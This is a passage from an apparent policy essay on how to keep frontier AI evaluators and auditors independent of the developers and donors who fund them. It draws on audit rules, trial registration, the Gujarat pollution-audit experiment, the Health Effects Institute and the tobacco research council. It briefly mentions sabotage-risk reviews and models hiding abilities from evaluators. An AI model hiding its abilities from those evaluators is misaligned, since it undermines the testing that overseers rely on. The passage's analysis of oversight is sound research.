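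The most ambitious proposals come from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, and his colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors disclose all their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period, which would cover the job moves that AEF-1's checklist missed. A new body would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US oversight board inspects accounting firms.

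Staff of METR, Apollo and SaferAI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and METR staff also helped write AEF-1. These organizations understand the work better than almost anyone, but they would also gain business from a rule requiring every developer to have an auditor, so governments shouldn't leave the details entirely to them.

#### Limits on income from one source

A cap on how much an auditor earns from one client would directly limit dependence, and the international ethics code for accountants has one. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of an accounting firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm has to consider an outside review of its work, and after five years it normally has to give up the client.

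The same ceiling would be hard to meet in AI. An evaluator funded only by fees would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and few evaluators could sign up seven frontier developers. The rest would need other income, probably from philanthropists or governments.

Donors can make a group dependent too. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. Many safety groups would struggle to meet the first rule if it were applied strictly, because Coefficient Giving is expected to supply over half of this year's listed giving. A group could comply by turning away some of Coefficient's money, but it would then have to make up the difference from much smaller funders.

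#### Legal requirements

Legislators have begun to require outside checks. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified independent evaluators. In June 2026 European officials were still working out what "independent" should mean, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject.

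When the law requires an audit, the developer can no longer choose whether to have one. But the Illinois law still lets the developer choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has much the same incentive to please the developer as in a voluntary audit.

### Protecting the findings

Medicine's main defence against selective reporting is registering trials and their main outcomes in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, after the national trial register opened.

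Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on an outcome other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have appeared successful, almost exactly the old rate. This is good reason to think registration caused much of the drop.

The comparison can't prove that registration caused the change, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to show a benefit, and researchers may already have found the drugs with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin also found that industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to a trial's chance of success. Their figures are therefore evidence that registration restrains researchers in general, but they don't show much about whether it removes a sponsorship effect. The antidepressant trials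 are better evidence on that, since journals reported negative company trials more accurately after registration became normal.

Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens reported in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers from the same period. Researchers may use this format for riskier ideas, which would widen the gap, but it is large enough that selective reporting could still explain much of it.

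A register also needs someone to check published results against it. In the COMPare project (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes properly. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A register of AI evaluations would need paid staff to make the same comparison, and the body that Brundage and colleagues propose for inspecting auditors would be well suited to the job.

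#### Who hires the auditor

Inspectors of factory pollution in India took part in an experiment that bears closely on Apollo's fees and Anthropic's deal with Accenture. In the state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of 473 factories, they changed the system in several ways:

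- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

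No study of AI evaluators is comparable to this experiment. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid. A second inspector can also check a reading by measuring the same chimney, while two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. There are also too few AI evaluators to assign them at random. Repeat measurements may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. A developer could give a second evaluator the same access for a small sample of tests, without the first evaluator knowing which ones.

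#### Recusal

Apollo removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) supports this kind of rule. She studied votes by the outside experts who advise the American drug regulator. Experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour, but those who also had ties to its competitors were not.

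The second finding supports choosing evaluators with several competing clients, though experts whom many companies want may also be better at the job or harder to sway. Recusal does not help when the whole organisation depends on a developer, because that developer then funds everyone's salary.

#### Showing what changed

METR has published both the original and revised versions of two of its Anthropic reviews, a safeguard that other evaluators could copy with little effort. In February 2026, it sent Anthropic a first version of its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised its own report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. The later version of METR's assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists the objections METR removed, so readers can judge whether Anthropic had fixed each problem or METR had given way. Two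 months later, METR again published both versions of its review of Anthropic's case on automated research, and recommended the original to readers.

This can't reveal objections that an evaluator never wrote down because it wanted the developer to invite it back. METR has acknowledged this pressure. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessments on terms fixed in advance, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would then have less need to win each new invitation, but they would still need the developer to renew their contract, so a long contract would protect them better than a short one.

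### Protecting the choice of questions

None of these measures would stop a funder from paying only for research on questions that suit it. Even a carefully registered study by an auditor who owns no shares can be about a subject that threatens nobody. To keep the research agenda independent, someone other than the interested funder has to decide what to study.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is probably the most successful example. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have jointly paid for its research on air pollution. An independent board runs the institute. One committee chooses the studies, and another, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not the sponsors like them.

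The institute faced its hardest test in the 1990s, after a Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups attacked the study when the government proposed stricter limits. Harvard gave its data to the institute, which chose an outside team to reanalyse them, partly with carmakers' money. The team reported in 2000 that the death rate was 28% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, slightly more than the 26% in the original study. This result strengthened the case for regulating carmakers.

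Both sponsors stood to gain from a referee that the other would accept, because carmakers feared that regulators would exaggerate the harm and regulators feared that carmakers would play it down. This account covers one organisation and is not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the evidence that rival sponsors push findings in opposite directions.

#### The tobacco industry's research council

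American cigarette companies set up a research body in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. On paper it had good safeguards, including a scientific advisory board of respected outsiders who approved grants. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), by the historian Allan Brandt, describes it as part of a public relations strategy. Much of the money went to the basic biology of cancer, which was worth studying but did little to settle whether cigarettes caused it. The companies could then cite the research as a sign that the question was still open. Industry lawyers also selected some "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. The council closed after the industry's 1998 legal settlement with American states.

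When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, most agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases, despite the companies' public doubts. Checking the honesty of individual grantees would have found little wrong, even though the programme as a whole served the companies well.

Outside scientists chose grants at both bodies. But the tobacco council had no sponsor that wanted to find the harmful effects of smoking, and its sponsors could set up special projects without going through the scientific board. A fund for AI research should therefore have at least one large contributor whose interests differ from the developers', and no contributor should be able to set up projects that bypass the scientists who choose grants.

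#### Pooled funds in AI

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund instead of hiring their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start the fund. Evaluators would then not depend on any one client. But people outside the industry would have to control the grants for the fund to avoid the tobacco council's weakness, because all the contributors would share an interest in some answers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would welcome a finding that nobody can safely train the next generation of models, for example, even though each might welcome a tough test of the other.

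The Alignment Project is more like the Health Effects Institute, because a government body runs it and charities contribute as well as developers. The government could make it a better safeguard at almost no cost by publishing how much each backer gave and whether any backer can object to a grant.

A fund could also allocate at least part of its money at random, an approach that counteracted industrial selection in simulations. It could first discard weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. Donors would lose some of their ability to back the best idea, so a lottery suits a field whose experts disagree about which ideas are best, as AI safety researchers often do.

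### Protecting credibility

Disclosure is the easiest and most common safeguard. It mainly lets readers adjust their trust, since a tie can bias a researcher just as much after it is declared. Funders in AI safety have not become steadily more open. Open Philanthropy, for example, published detailed accounts of its staff's relationships with grantees in its early years, including who lived with whom, but stopped publishing most of them in 2017.

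Readers of a grant announcement now usually can't tell whether the person who recommended the grant had a close tie to the recipient. Coefficient Giving still has internal rules for handling such ties, and people have a reasonable claim to privacy about their friends and housemates. But it could publish the kind of tie and how it was handled without naming anyone. For example, it could say that one of three people involved was a close friend of a grantee's director and took no part in the decision.

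#### Can disclosure backfire?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but they received suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the volunteer guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the volunteer guessed high suggested about $20 when the volunteer didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the volunteer did.

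Volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made larger errors than volunteers who didn't know about the incentive. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, and that disclosing the conflict also made them feel freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

An evaluator has more to lose than a stranger giving advice about a jar of coins, because other researchers can repeat much of its work and it needs a reputation for accuracy to get the next job. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that METR's disclosures make its reports worse. It is better evidence that a disclosure doesn't tell readers how much to correct for a conflict of interest. Even experienced readers may not correct for it at all. Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues published a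 randomised trial at a medical journal in 2019, in which peer reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest rated the papers no differently from reviewers who didn't.

Disclosure seems to do more good when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose to avoid it. An AI researcher deciding whether to keep a developer's shares might sell them if every paper had to mention them, which would reduce the conflict regardless of how readers respond to disclosures.

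A useful disclosure would also let readers work out which conclusions to doubt. They need to know which company or shareholder paid, roughly what share of the group's income it supplied, who could block publication, and whether anyone involved has since taken a job with the funder. A statement such as "This project received support from industry" leaves all of this out. Reporting later jobs would mean updating the disclosure after publication, which journals rarely ask for but which is easy to do on a website.

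### What it costs to refuse money

METR has shown that an evaluator can refuse developers' money and still grow. The Moloch essay predicted that METR would fall behind without substantial support from outside the industry. Whether METR's new funding commitments count as outside support depends on the donors, some of whom may hold shares in developers.

METR is also one of the best-known organisations in the field, and a lesser-known group with the same rules might never open. Before its recent success, METR told donors that its main constraint was hiring, because it had to compete for staff with developers, whose pay was rising rapidly. A group that turns down the richest donors will sometimes lose good researchers to the companies it wants to check.

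The invented testers from the previous section give a rough idea of when refusing developer money is worth it. The independent tester caught 80% of unsafe models and the conflicted one caught 40%. Suppose developer money would pay for three conflicted testers in place of one independent tester, and that the three made their mistakes independently. All three would miss an unsafe model 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so at least one would catch it 78% of the time. At least one would also raise a false alarm on about 14% of safe models, compared with 10% for the independent tester.

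Three conflicted testers are thus slightly worse than one independent tester. In this example, an evaluator should refuse developer money if it can still do about a third of the work without it. The case for refusing is stronger if the conflicted testers tend to miss the same problems, which is likely when they all want to please the same company. The case is weaker if the bias is smaller than assumed, or if nobody would do the testing without the money.

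Free access to models would be the hardest thing for METR to give up, because its investigation at OpenAI used so much of it. Paying the normal price would remove the favour, but it would also send donors' money to the developers under investigation. It would be better to legally require developers to give accredited evaluators a set amount of access, so that evaluators had no reason to feel indebted for it.
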